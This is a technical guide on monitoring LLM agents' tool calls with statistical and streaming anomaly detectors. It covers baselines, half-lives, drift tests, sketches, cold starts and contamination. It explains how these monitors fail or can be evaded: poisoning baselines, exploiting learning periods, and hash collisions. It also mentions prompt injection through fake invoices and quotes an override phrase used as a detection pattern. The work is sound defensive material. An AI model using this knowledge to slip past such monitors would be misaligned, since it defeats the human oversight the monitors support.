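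The plugin can also keep a separate mean and variance for each hour of the day or each hour of the week. This might suit agents that run on a schedule, although the 168 hourly averages for a week take much longer to fill than a single average.

A different problem arises when an agent's results never vary. If every lookup has returned one row, the standard deviation is zero, so a result of two rows scores as infinitely unusual. The system needs a minimum standard deviation to prevent this.

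Result sizes also need a logarithmic scale because a few legitimate results are enormous. Suppose an agent has had 99 results of 10 rows each and one month-end report of 50,000. The report raises the mean to 510 and the standard deviation to about 5,000. A supplier export of 18,000 rows is then 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, which stays below an alert threshold of five. If the system records log(1 + rows) instead, the export is 8.7 standard deviations above the mean. Equal distances on this scale represent equal ratios, so one large report inflates the standard deviation less.

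Unusually large results are hard to detect when result sizes vary widely. In a synthetic test of the *agentnorm* library, its developers made one result in each run ten times its usual size. With false alarms limited to 1% of runs, the library caught 4.8% of these results, compared with 26.1% at 30 times the usual size and 69.3% at 100 times. Allowing false alarms on 20% of runs raised detection of the tenfold increase to only 30.7%. The developers explain that because result sizes are so uneven, the threshold has to be 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. Keeping a separate baseline for each tool should narrow the spread, since a lookup and a monthly report would no longer share one average.

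### Which tool follows which

Someone who hides instructions in a fake invoice may want the agent to skip a check and go straight to the payment. The tools and result sizes would be familiar, but the order of the tool calls would be unusual.

To detect this, the system counts pairs of consecutive calls and records how each run starts and ends. It scores each call by the surprisal of its tool given the previous one. Each call updates one count, and the number of counts is at most the square of the number of tools.

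Suppose the invoice agent has read an invoice 1,000 times. It looked for the purchase order next in 950 cases, checked the supplier's record next in the other 50, and never queued a payment next. With α set to 1 and five possible tools, a payment at that point has a probability of 1/1,005 and a surprisal of 10 bits. If the baseline ignored the sequence of actions, the same payment would score 2.3 bits.

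Longer sequences carry more information but need far more data. An agent with 50 tools has 2,500 possible pairs and 125,000 possible triples, and at 200 calls a day it will not produce most of the triples within its lifetime. Canale's model, which used the previous two events, illustrates the danger of longer sequences with its 14,000 false alarms a day. A system can use the triple where it has enough examples and fall back on the pair where it doesn't.

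Some agents run several tools at once. According to the *agentnorm* documentation, the starts and ends of these calls then interleave in the log. Two parallel calls may appear in either order depending only on their speed, so a sequence model should treat them as a group or sort them in a fixed order.

Pair counts work well for detecting extra calls in a routine. In the synthetic test, agentnorm's sequence detector alone caught 93.6% of runs with three extra copies of ordinary calls. It caught 70.6% of runs with the same call ten times in a row, while a simple check on the number of calls caught all of them.

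*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews several more elaborate models of agents' behaviour. TraceAegis compares a graph of each run with learned templates. Its reported F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, is above 0.94 out of 1, but it needs labelled templates for every scenario. TrajAD checks each run with a specially trained language model, which requires labelled data and more computation per check. MindGuard has a reported average precision of 94% to 99% at detecting tools with malicious descriptions, but it has to read the internal attention weights of the agent's model, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually can't see. Pair counts don't need labelled data, a specially trained model or attention weights, and an analyst can read the reason for an alert directly from the table.

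### Trees for many features at once

A call can look ordinary on each measure and still combine them in an unusual way. An agent may often fetch 5,000 rows at night and often send data outside the company by day, but never fetch 5,000 rows and send them outside within the same minute. Keeping an exact count for every combination of size, time and destination would take too much data. Tree methods instead divide the space of possible calls into regions and count how many past calls fell in each.

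The best-known streaming version is the *Half-Space Tree*, from Tan, Ting and Liu (2011), in *Fast Anomaly Detection for Streaming Data*. The system builds the trees before it has seen any data:

1. It rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each tree and feature, it picks a random number s between 0 and 1 and sets a working range centred on s that is wide enough to cover all the data. With s = 0.3, the range is −1.1 to 1.7.
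3. It picks a feature at random and cuts that feature's range at its midpoint, which makes two half-spaces. It then cuts each half in the same way, down to a depth of 15.

The first cut in a feature falls at s, so each tree cuts the space in different places. The standard settings are 25 trees and windows of 250 events. Each event in the first window travels down every tree and adds one to the count of each region it passes through.

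To score a new event, the system sends it down each tree until it reaches the bottom or a region with no more than 25 earlier events. The tree's score is

r · 2^k

where r is the number of events in the region and k is its depth. A region at depth k covers 1/2^k of the working space, so this measures how crowded the region is for its size. If 250 events were spread evenly, every region would score 250. Suppose an ordinary invoice read ends at depth 9 in a region with 20 earlier calls. It scores 20 × 512, or 10,240. The supplier export ends at depth 3 in a region with one earlier call and scores 8. The system adds up the scores from the 25 trees, and a low total means an anomaly.

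Meanwhile, a second set of counters records the current window. After every 250 events, these counts replace the old ones, while the trees stay the same. For a single agent, 250 calls cover only a day and a quarter, so a job that runs every Friday would look new each time. A larger window would help with this problem.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on six datasets and measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal event. Guessing gives 0.5. With regular updates, the trees scored between 0.875 and 0.999. On a stream that switched from one kind of network traffic to another, they scored 0.996 with updates and 0.387 without them. On four of the six datasets, the trees beat a method that received the correct label after every event.

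Memory is the main resource required. A tree of depth 15 has 65,535 regions, so 25 trees have about 1.6 million. Storing two four-byte counters per region takes 13 megabytes per agent, or 13 gigabytes for the company's 1,000 agents. A system could save most of this memory by storing only the regions that contain events.

*Online Isolation Forest* (Leveni, Cassales and colleagues, 2024) instead builds its trees to fit the data. Each tree starts as one region that covers the events seen so far. A region splits after collecting 32 events at the top of the tree, 64 one level down, 128 at the next level, and so on. Each split is at a random value of a random feature. The system doesn't keep a list of each region's events, so it estimates how many belong on each side by scattering random points across the region.

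The system also keeps the latest 2,048 events. When a new one arrives, it removes the oldest and lowers the counts along that event's path. If a region no longer holds enough events to justify its split, its two halves merge again. Busy parts of the space therefore have deep branches, and empty parts have shallow ones. *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Data Streams* (2025), which uses the method on data from industrial equipment, gives the score as

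s = 2^(−D / log₂(ω/η))

where D is the event's average depth across all trees, ω is the window size and η is the number of events needed for the first split. With ω = 2,048 and η = 32, an event at an average depth of 4 scores 0.63 and one at a depth of 1 scores 0.89. Here a high score means an anomaly.

For one agent, 2,048 calls cover about ten days. Each of the 32 trees typically has around 31 regions, so the forest has about 1,000, compared with 1.6 million for Half-Space Trees.

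Leveni and colleagues compared the two methods on 11 datasets. Online Isolation Forest had a median AUC of 0.866 and a median running time of 30 seconds, compared with 0.739 and 323 seconds for Half-Space Trees. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Half-Space Trees ran with their default window of 250 events, and some of the difference in speed may come from how the programs were written. Both methods came close to their final accuracy within the first 1,000 events, which would take an agent at the invented company five days. In a separate test, sudden changes in the data hurt every method the researchers tried.

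Half-Space Trees scored 0.998 on the Mulcross dataset in the original paper but 0.011 in the later one, which means they ranked nearly every anomaly as more normal than the normal events. Anomalies make up 10% of Mulcross and form two dense clusters. Leveni and colleagues blame these clusters for the low score, because they break the assumption that anomalies lie in sparse regions. The original experiment trained the trees only on normal data, which is probably why it avoided the problem. A live system can't guarantee that it learns only from normal events. If a hijacked agent repeats the same malicious call often enough, the region around that call fills up and the call starts to look normal.

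Both methods also need well-chosen features. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) notes that random cuts can't divide a high-dimensional space finely enough. A path with 15 cuts can use at most 15 features, so giving the trees a separate feature for each of 500 tools would leave most tools out of most paths. A handful of numbers works better, such as the call's surprisal, the logarithm of its result size and the time since the previous call. The logarithm matters here too because, as *SampleHST* (2022) explains, rescaling counts that contain a few extreme values can squeeze the ordinary ones into one end of the range, where random cuts rarely separate them.

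A neural network can also produce the features. Mungari, Bifet and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, use one to convert each connection between two computers into a list of numbers that reflects its place in the computer network, and then score the list with Half-Space Trees. They report better results than existing methods on seven cyberattack datasets. The same approach might work for connections between agents and tools, but an analyst would find it hard to explain an alert based on numbers produced by a neural network. Half-Space Trees alone have a milder form of this problem, since their total score doesn't show which feature was unusual. CapyMOA's *anomaly* module includes both methods.

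### Sketches for very large numbers of entities

The invented company doesn't need to save memory when storing its counts. A thousand agents with five tools each need only 5,000 counts, which take up very little space. But a security service that monitors 1,000 such companies might store 100 million pairs, each made up of an agent and something it has used. At 100 bytes a pair, storing them exactly takes 10 gigabytes. *Sketches* are compact summaries that give approximate answers and take much less space.

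A *Bloom filter* replaces the set of things seen. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a pair, the system applies several hash functions to the pair's name, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a pair, it looks at the same positions. If any bit is 0, the pair is definitely new. If all are 1, the pair has probably been seen before, but other pairs may have set those bits.

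With seven hash functions and just under ten bits per pair, the filter stores the 100 million pairs in 120 megabytes and wrongly treats about 1% of new pairs as familiar. Missing those first uses is tolerable when most first uses are harmless, and the filter never flags a familiar pair as new. An ordinary Bloom filter can't delete a pair, because other pairs may share its bits. A simple remedy is to start a new filter each month and check both the current and previous ones.

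A *Count-Min sketch* replaces the counts with a table that has a few rows of counters and a different hash function for each row. Each call adds one to a single counter in every row. To look up a pair, the system reads the pair's counter in each row and takes the smallest value, since collisions with other pairs can only make a counter too high. Decay works as before, by multiplying every counter by the same factor.

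A Count-Min sketch with ln(1/δ) rows of e/ε counters each (e ≈ 2.718) overestimates a count by at most ε times the total, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the security service uses five rows of 2.7 million four-byte counters, or 54 megabytes. With a 14-day half-life and 200 million calls a day, its total settles near 4.1 billion, so the estimate for a pair is too high by at most about 4,100 calls in over 99% of lookups. That is accurate enough for a pair with a million calls, but a pair that has never occurred could appear to have thousands. Count-Min sketches are therefore least reliable for the rare events that matter most to a novelty detector, and the service should use a Bloom filter to check whether a pair is new.

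Mungari and colleagues note a related limit, that detectors built on these sketches are good at finding bursts but may struggle with anomalies unrelated to frequency.

anomstream, an open-source toolkit for streaming anomaly detection, includes both sketches. It also offers HyperLogLog, which estimates how many different items an entity has used without storing them. That would help with the agent that reads every supplier's record, because its number of distinct suppliers rises sharply.

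An attacker who knows the hash functions could choose a new file name or web address that collides with known ones, so that it looks familiar. Mixing a secret random number into each hash prevents this. anomstream does so in the part that groups similar alerts.

### Choosing a model

For most agents, a sensible start is a set of things seen, decayed counts, and a running mean of the logarithm of result size. Pair counts are worth adding when the order of calls matters, as it does for payments. Trees make sense once the simpler models work and the team has examples of odd combinations those models miss. The storage figures in the table use the settings described above.

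| To detect | Model | Storage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of a tool, table or recipient | Set of things seen | One entry per item | Many harmless flags for agents with varied work |
| Use of a rare item | Decayed counts and surprisal | A count and a time per item | Blind to total volume; scores for unseen items depend on α |
| An unusually large result or long call | Running mean and variance, on a log scale | Three numbers per feature | Unreliable with few observations; misses moderate increases |
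| Familiar tools in an odd order | Pair counts | At most the square of the number of tools | Confused by parallel calls; misses longer patterns |
| Odd combinations of a few numerical features | Half-Space Trees | Up to 1.6 million regions per agent | Repeated attacks can look normal; alerts are hard to explain |
| The same, with less memory | Online Isolation Forest | About 1,000 regions and the last 2,048 events per agent | Loses accuracy after sudden changes; alerts are hard to explain |
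| First use among very many pairs | Bloom filter | About ten bits per pair | Misses about 1% of first uses; can't forget single pairs |
| Heavy use among very many pairs | Count-Min sketch | A table of fixed size for all pairs | Overstates the counts of rare pairs |

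## Letting the baseline change without learning the wrong thing

Suppose the invented company starts buying from abroad, and its invoice agent begins calling a currency-conversion tool 40 times a day. A baseline that never changes would give every one of those calls a high novelty score indefinitely. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

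The opposite design adds each event to the baseline straight after scoring it. OPSWAT's *ML Anomaly Detections*, the documentation for a network security product, describes a detector that needs no scheduled retraining because every event updates the model. But such a baseline also adapts to an attack. The invoice agent's first supplier export scores 12.0 bits of surprisal. If every export goes into the counts immediately, the eleventh scores 8.6 bits and the 101st only 5.4.

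### Choosing a half-life

The half-life determines where a baseline sits between these two extremes. The figures below are for an agent with a long history and a steady number of calls a day.

| Half-life | Share of the baseline from the last 14 days | Weight of an event after 30 days | Weight of an event after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 75% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 14 days | 50% | 23% | 1.2% |
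| 30 days | 28% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 90 days | 10% | 79% | 50% |

With a half-life of 14 days, the currency tool reaches half its eventual share of the baseline after two weeks. But if the auditors ask the agent to export the supplier table once a quarter, each export has only about 1% of its weight left by the next one, so the export looks new every time, even after years.

A longer half-life helps less than the table suggests. With a 90-day half-life, the previous export still has half its weight when the next one occurs, but the total count is also much larger because it includes more of the agent's ordinary calls. The next export therefore scores 14.1 bits, compared with 14.7 for a tool the agent has never used. The baseline also takes three months to give the currency tool half its proper share. Quarterly work needs a separate remedy, and the team can choose the half-life to suit everyday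 work.

*The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) recommended 30 days for human users. AWS suggests a rolling window of a week for agents that developers are still changing and a month or longer for stable ones. A team can also replay a few months of harmless logs with several half-lives and see which gives the lowest average surprisal, and so best predicts the agent's calls. Common calls dominate that average, so it reflects little of how well each half-life predicts rare ones.

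The half-life can also be measured in events instead of days. Suppose the company pauses the invoice agent for 180 days. With a 14-day half-life, its decayed count of 4,140 calls falls below one. When the agent returns, a familiar tool scores 5.5 bits, almost the same as a new tool at 5.7. NIDES avoided this problem in most of its measures of recent behaviour by ageing them according to the number of audit records. Javitz and Valdes explain that this kept profiles continuous over nights and weekends. However, a busy day then ages the history faster. If the half-life is 2,800 calls, or two normal weeks, one runaway job of 2,800 calls halves the weight of everything before it.

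### Keeping rare work familiar

One way to handle quarterly work is to keep a slow and a fast baseline side by side. NIDES did this with a long-term profile and a short-term profile whose half-life was about 100 audit records. The two profiles always differed somewhat because people concentrate on a few tasks at a time. Anderson and colleagues explain that NIDES therefore issued a warning only when the gap was large compared with that subject's past gaps.

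The company might use a fast baseline with a half-life of seven days and a slow one with a half-life of 180 days. If the export tool appears in the slow baseline but hardly at all in the fast one, an old task has probably returned. If the currency tool is common in the fast baseline and rare in the slow one, the agent's work has changed recently. Keeping both baselines doubles the number of stored counts, but they still take little space. A greater danger is that if the company treats a call as normal whenever either baseline contains it, an attack will become normal as quickly as the fast baseline adapts. Analysts should therefore use the fast baseline to help explain alerts, without letting it cancel them.

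Another remedy is to add calendar features, such as separate counts for the first week of each quarter, when the auditors' export is routine. These counts have to combine the date with the tool. Javitz and Valdes describe a user who opens a certain file every day, but only in the hour after lunch. NIDES tracked files and hours separately, so it would not have detected the user opening that file at nine in the morning.

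These calendar counts fill slowly because a baseline for the first week of the quarter receives data only four times a year. The company's agents last 50 days on average, so few would do the same quarterly job twice. The counts therefore need to be kept for each job or deployment rather than each agent, and they should age by the quarter instead of by the day.

The easiest remedy is to remember rare items for longer. Alongside the decayed counts, the system keeps a list of items seen and the date each was last used, and deletes an entry only after, say, 400 days without use, which is long enough to cover annual tasks. The alert can then read "last used 91 days ago" instead of "never used". The drawback is that a tool the agent no longer needs stays familiar for over a year. *Efficient data stream classification via probabilistic adaptive windows* (Bifet, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2013) applies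 a similar idea to whole events, using a window that keeps some older examples as well as the latest ones.

NIDES had no such list and eventually discarded items whose probability had decayed too far, so "new" in NIDES meant "not used recently". It also pooled a user's rarest files into one category with a combined probability of about 1%, because an intruder who browses many rarely used files raises the total noticeably even if no single file stands out. Javitz and Valdes acknowledge that pooling makes it harder to spot an intruder who keeps using one rare file.

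### Telling a lasting change from one odd day

Drift detectors look for changes that persist. The *Page-Hinkley test* comes from industrial quality control and works by adding up small deviations. Suppose the invoice agent usually averages 40 calls per run. The team chooses a tolerance of 2 and a threshold of 15, and the system keeps a running total, g, that starts at zero. At the end of each day, it does the following:

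1. It calculates the day's average number of calls per run, x.
2. It subtracts the usual average μ and the tolerance δ from x, and adds the result to g.
3. If g is below zero, it resets g to zero.
4. If g is above the threshold λ, it reports a lasting increase.

In symbols, the update is

g ← max(0, g + x − μ − δ)

If the average jumps to 52 for one day, g rises to 10. When the average returns to 40, g falls by 2 a day and reaches zero five days later without an alarm. But if the average rises to 46 and stays there, g goes to 4, 8, 12 and 16, which triggers an alarm on the fourth day.

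One extreme day can still trigger the test. A day with an average of 60 would add 18 to the total, so the team might cap each day's addition at 10. The test detects only increases, as *Metric Hub* (2026) points out, so a team that cares about decreases needs a second total with the signs reversed. It also tracks only the average, so it may miss a change in which half the agent's runs become very short and half very long.

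The tolerance and threshold have to suit how much the data normally vary. An example in the documentation for CapyMOA, an open-source library for data streams, runs the test on 2,000 random numbers, which are 0 or 1 at first and between 4 and 7 from item 999 onwards. The test reports the change at item 1,014, after 16 of the larger numbers. It then reports another at item 1,685, although the numbers are still generated in the same way. The default tolerance is only 0.005, so ordinary ups and downs probably accumulated until they reached the default threshold of 50. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) remarks that normal variation gets little attention in the literature on drift detection, although control charts in factories are designed around it.

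False alarms also become more common when successive values are correlated. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, found that Page-Hinkley raised about ten times too many alarms when run on individual measurements, and used averages of 100 measurements instead. An agent's calls within one run are also correlated, so averages over a run or a day are a better input than single calls.

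*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) proposed *ADWIN*, an algorithm that keeps a window of recent data and lets it grow while the data stay stable. As values arrive, ADWIN tries different places to split the window into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The required difference is larger when either part is short, so one odd day rarely causes a cut. The team does not need to specify a usual average or a timescale. Bifet and Gavaldà also proved limits on ADWIN's rates of false alarms and missed changes.

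Dropping the older part removes everything in it, including last quarter's export, so it's safer to use ADWIN only to detect the change and let a separate rule decide what happens to the baseline. *A Sysmon Incremental Learning System for Ransomware Analysis and Detection* (2025) describes a system that resets its detection model whenever ADWIN detects a change, but that system has labels showing which past events were malicious. A company with no labels for its agents' calls would take a bigger risk by resetting automatically.

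The risk arises because a drift detector measures only whether a change lasts, not whether it is legitimate. If a hijacked agent makes six extra calls in every run for a fortnight, the Page-Hinkley test reports the same lasting increase as it would if a new accounting procedure had added those calls. A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to ask the agent's owner what has changed before accepting the new behaviour. The wireless study also suggests that the choice of detector matters less than how the system adapts after an alarm. Replacing the study's own detector with a Page-Hinkley test that raised no more false alarms gave almost identical results, and most of the benefit came from the adaptation.

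### New prompts, models and tools

Many changes in an agent's behaviour need no detector because the company causes them. A new prompt, model or tool permission is a known *change point*, after which older data may no longer describe the agent. The system should record each one as a new version, with the date and a list of what changed. AWS similarly recommends showing anomalies and deployments on the same dashboard.

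Outside tools can change as well. *MCPShield* (2026), a defence for agents that connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, compares a tool server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour. Its signals include changes in description and in the number of tools. A language model then scores the evidence. Its instructions are not to treat change alone as malicious, and to give high scores only when the behaviour contradicts the tool's description or has risky side effects.

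*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that a model's behaviour can shift while its public name stays the same. The *agentnorm* library includes a test for such unannounced changes. The team saves a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, collects new answers later, and compares the length and letter patterns of the two sets. With ten prompts, the test distinguished Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Amazon's Nova Pro in 99.4% of trials, but Claude Haiku 4.5 from Nova Lite in only 46.6%. Twenty prompts raised the second figure to 96.0%. Five prompts can never give a significant result, because the lowest possible p-value is then 1/16, above the usual limit of 1/20. The trials compared different companies' models, and a quiet update to one model might be much harder to detect. The test also compares the text of the answers, so it may miss a change in how the agent uses tools.

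Once the team knows about a new version, it can reset the baseline, carry it over at reduced weight, or keep a baseline for each version. Suppose version 3.3 of the invoice agent replaces one of its five usual tools with the currency tool. The table gives the surprisal of three calls, using the invoice agent's earlier counts.

| Treatment of the old baseline | Familiar tool, first call | Supplier export, first call | Currency tool, after one day's use |
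|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero | 5.6 bits | 5.6 bits | 2.6 bits |
| Carry over 25% of the weight | 2.4 bits | 10.1 bits | 4.9 bits |
| Carry over everything | 2.3 bits | 12.0 bits | 6.7 bits |

Resetting the baseline adapts fastest, but at first the new baseline can't distinguish an export from an invoice. agentnorm starts a new baseline for each version so that a release doesn't trigger a flood of alerts. On versions with no history, the library switches off its checks on sequences and on the number of calls. In its developers' tests, it then caught none of 1,000 runs with bursts or extra calls. A company that releases weekly and resets each time will have to score a version with no history every week.

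Carrying over one quarter of the weight looks like the best compromise for a small change. The export still stands out, and the currency tool becomes part of the baseline sooner than it would with the full history. None of the three treatments can distinguish the first currency conversion from the first export, because both tools are new. The release record can, because it lists the currency tool but not the export tool.

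The right fraction to carry over depends on how much the new version differs from the old one, which the team can measure before release. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running the same scenario repeatedly to establish how much an agent's behaviour normally varies. The company could process the same 50 invoices several times with each version. It can carry over everything if the versions differ no more than repeated runs of one version do, and should reset if they hardly resemble each other.

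Keeping both baselines makes sense while both versions are in use, as in a gradual release, or while the company may need to return to the old version. *CAShift* (2025), a study of attack detection in cloud logs, found that detectors became much less accurate when normal behaviour shifted. Retraining on newer data helped overall but could weaken detection on the older kind of data. Separate baselines avoid that loss if the log records which version made each call. They take twice the storage, and the team has to remember to retire the old baseline.

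### Controlling what enters the baseline

Ordinary mistakes can put harmful events into a baseline, and attackers can deliberately contaminate a history. Several safeguards reduce the damage, with different drawbacks.

Scoring each event before adding it to the baseline takes almost no extra work, but it's easy to get the order wrong. One code sample in the agentnorm documentation saves a run to the history, fits the monitor to that history and then scores the same run, so a tool's first use no longer looks new. Even the right order only helps catch the first bad event, because the second is compared with a baseline that includes the first.

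The system can hold flagged events out of the baseline until someone reviews them, so that they don't distort later scores. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection in Edge Streams* (2020) describes MIDAS-F, an automatic version of this for connections between computers. It stores the current period's counts separately and merges them into the history at the end of the period only if the latest anomaly score is below a threshold. *Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2023) explains that an earlier version recorded everything, so the score rose at the start of an attack and then fell as the attack's own connections entered the history.

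The main drawback of holding events is the time it takes to review them. At the invented company, reviewing 50 first uses a day at five minutes each would take over four hours. Javitz and Valdes insisted that profiles update without human help, since a system might have thousands of them. But if nobody reviews the held events, the baseline is effectively frozen for the behaviour that has changed. Holding events also shrinks the standard deviation if the system always leaves out the largest results, so more ordinary results look extreme. A reasonable compromise is to require approval for exports, payments and other actions that could do serious harm, and let the rest enter the baseline after a fixed delay unless someone objects.

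A seven-day delay gives the company a week to discover an incident before its events count as normal. During that week, a legitimate new tool keeps scoring as new, so the system should raise one alert per tool instead of one per call. The delay also lengthens the cold start. If an agent needs ten days of history, its cold start lasts 17 days instead of ten, and the number of agents in cold start at any moment rises from 200 to 340.

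A daily cap limits how much one day's calls can change the baseline. Suppose a faulty or hijacked agent exports the supplier table 2,000 times in a day. If all those calls are counted, the next export scores 1.6 bits, so it looks more normal than reading an invoice. If the cap is five calls a day for a new tool, the next export scores 9.4 bits. The same cap slows legitimate learning, since only 35 of the currency tool's first 280 calls would be counted. Doubling the cap on each day that the tool appears allows all the currency tool's calls to count from the fourth day, but it weakens the protection against faults or attacks that last several days.

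Some contamination will get through anyway, so the system should save a snapshot of the baseline every day. After an incident, the team restores the last clean snapshot and replays the harmless events since then. At 100 bytes each, the company's 5,000 counts take only half a megabyte a day, but ninety daily snapshots of the Half-Space Trees for all 1,000 agents would take about 1.2 terabytes. Replaying also requires the original log, including any private data in it, and agentnorm keeps that log in an append-only file because a record that someone can rewrite is less useful in an investigation. The hardest part may be establishing when the contamination began. If nobody knows, the team has to restore an older snapshot and lose more legitimate history.

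Finally, the team can test an updated baseline before using it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a system that detects when an agent departs from its intended role, lets users mark each alert as right or wrong and proposes a new set of reference examples from their answers. It then runs the same evaluation on the old and new sets to check whether the update makes detection worse. A team can do the same for a behavioural baseline by running the old and new versions on the same collection of ordinary and known bad calls. If the old baseline flags a bulk export and the new one doesn't, the team should find out which recent events caused the change before accepting the update. Someone has to keep the collection current as the agents' work changes, and the test can reveal a loss of sensitivity only to the kinds of attack in the collection.

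## Deciding how to treat an entity with no history

The invented company starts 20 new agents a day, so about 200 are in their cold start at any time. *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from the vendor Exabeam, notes that many agents never establish a baseline because they exist for only a single operation.

### What an untreated detector does

A detector that makes no allowance for new agents can mistake their normal behaviour for suspicious behaviour. This happened in a test of *agentnorm*, a small open-source library. Its developers fitted five detectors on one population of agents, then scored runs known to be harmless from a real agent outside that population. At least one detector flagged every run. The developers reported these results themselves, and they come from one deployment.

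| Detector | What it checks | Harmless runs flagged | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Amount of data returned | 0% | 0% |
| Sequence | Order of the calls | 0% | 0% |
| Scope | Access to another principal's data | 0% | 0% |
| Novel tool | Tools this agent has never used | 100% | 0% |
| Rate | Number of calls per run | 53.6% | Off |
| Any of the five | | 100% | 0% |

The novel-tool detector alone was enough to flag every run, because it compared each tool with the agent's own past and this agent had none. The rate detector failed because different kinds of agent make very different numbers of calls. The developers give the example of one agent that sorts support requests in three calls and another that writes reports in 40. The volume detector needed no change because it already compared new agents with the wider population.

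If the company's 200 newcomers each make five runs a day, a detector like this would flag all 1,000 runs. To fix this, the developers made the novel-tool detector use evidence from other agents and switched off the rate detector for newcomers. The false alarms disappeared, but the developers had only tens of real runs to test on. Even with no false alarms in 30 runs, the true rate could plausibly be nearly 10%, or up to 100 false alarms a day at the company.

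### Learning periods

The simplest treatment is to raise no alerts until a new entity has been active for a while. AWS's *GuardDuty RDS Protection*, which documents a database monitoring service, warns that a new database may go up to two weeks without an alert about unusual activity. Microsoft similarly switches off a check on unfamiliar sign-ins for each new user. For agents' running costs, AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds.

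The table applies these periods to the company. It assumes that every agent lasts exactly 50 days.

| What the product learns | Documented period | Company's agents in this period at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on a new database (AWS) | Up to 14 days | Up to 280 |
| Where a new user signs in from (Microsoft) | 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first | Up to 280 |
| Other properties of a new user's sign-ins (Microsoft) | At least 5 days | At least 100 |
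| Sign-ins by software accounts (Microsoft) | 2 to 60 days | 40 to 1,000 |
| AI agents' costs (AWS) | 14 to 28 days | 280 to 560 |

If building a baseline took the longest time in the range for software accounts, no agent at the company would last until its baseline was ready. Microsoft also keeps a baseline for each AI agent but does not say how long each one takes to build.

A silent period is easy to explain, but it suppresses correct alerts along with false ones. It is also predictable. An attacker who can create a new agent gets up to two weeks without behavioural alerts, and anything the agent does in that time may become part of its baseline. If hidden text in an invoice makes a new agent export the supplier table every day in its first week, the export will already look familiar when alerts begin.

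Some learning periods start when a company installs a product or writes a rule, regardless of how long the monitored entities have existed. Dirteam's *What's New in Microsoft Defender for Identity in September 2023* (2023) describes a 30-day learning period for each new installation of the product, which monitors company accounts. Datadog gives one kind of detection rule a seven-day period by default and restarts it whenever someone modifies the rule. A small edit could therefore stop the rule from raising alerts for a week for every agent it covers.

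An agent that arrives after such a period still has to be handled separately. If the rule keeps one list of familiar tools for the whole company, a new invoice agent's ordinary calls raise no alert. Its first supplier export raises no alert either, because 30 other agents use the export tool. If the rule keeps a list for each agent, all six of the new agent's tools look new.

Teams can skip the learning period for the alerts that matter most. Microsoft lets administrators lower the thresholds of certain alerts, such as those for suspected forged login tickets, so that they work immediately, though this produces more alerts. A test mode lowers all of these thresholds at once, for at most 60 days. Skipping the learning period makes most sense for events that are rare in legitimate work and serious when they happen.

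### Waiting for enough observations

Some of an agent's signals build up a history much faster than others, but a single learning period applies the same wait to all of them. InfluxData's plugin instead requires at least ten values for each signal's general average and five for each of its hourly averages. Both kinds of average update from the first value onwards.

The invoice agent reads eight invoices in each run, so it collects the ten values needed for result size during its second run. If it also produces one report a month, collecting ten values for report size takes ten months. The agent can therefore be past its cold start for one signal while still in it for another.

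These minimums are low for agents. Calls within a run are correlated, so counting runs or days is safer than counting calls, although it lengthens the wait.

The monitoring software can also lose an established agent's history. By default, the plugin tracks 1,000 series of values and drops the least recently used when it needs space. With one series for each of an agent's five tools, the company would have 5,000 series across all its agents, and a dropped series would apparently start again from nothing. After a restart, the plugin also ignores saved models more than 24 hours old. The company would need to change both settings to avoid losing history.

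### Fixed rules until history exists

Fixed rules can partly substitute for a baseline while it is still forming. *zeph-mcp 0.19.2* (Andrei G, 2026), which is open-source software, uses them to check the text that outside tools return to an agent. For each tool server, it converts clean outputs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps a running average. It treats a new output as anomalous if the output is too far from that average. Until the server has produced a minimum number of clean outputs, the software searches each output for known prompt-injection phrases, such as "ignore all instructions". This search works from the first output, but an attacker can avoid it by using different words.

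Andrei G acknowledges in a code comment that an attacker who controls the early outputs can still exploit the cold start. Suppose the minimum is ten outputs, and three of the first ten come from an attacker and pass the search. Those three make up 30% of the average. Each later output counts for only 1%, which stops an attacker from shifting the average quickly but also slows recovery. It takes 69 clean outputs to halve the attacker's share.

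Limits on volume are another kind of fixed rule. AWS suggests starting with alerts for when an agent makes tool calls at three times its baseline rate, or when a session uses five times the agent's average number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). A new agent has no baseline, so the company has to take the figure from test runs or from other agents that do the same job. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that normal behaviour varies too much between types of agent for a shared threshold, so one limit for all 1,000 agents would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

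### Using another entity's history

A replacement agent can inherit its predecessor's baseline, as ARMO lets a new copy of a program use the history of its whole deployment from the start. Inheritance works best when the replacement does the same job with nearly the same instructions. If the old agent was hijacked, the company should check its baseline before reusing it, because the baseline may include the attacker's calls as normal behaviour.

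The first agent of its kind has no predecessor, so its developer can write a template instead, as Denning proposed for new users in 1987. The template would list the tools the agent should need and how much data it should read. The developer's expectations may be wrong, so the agent's real behaviour should gradually replace the template.

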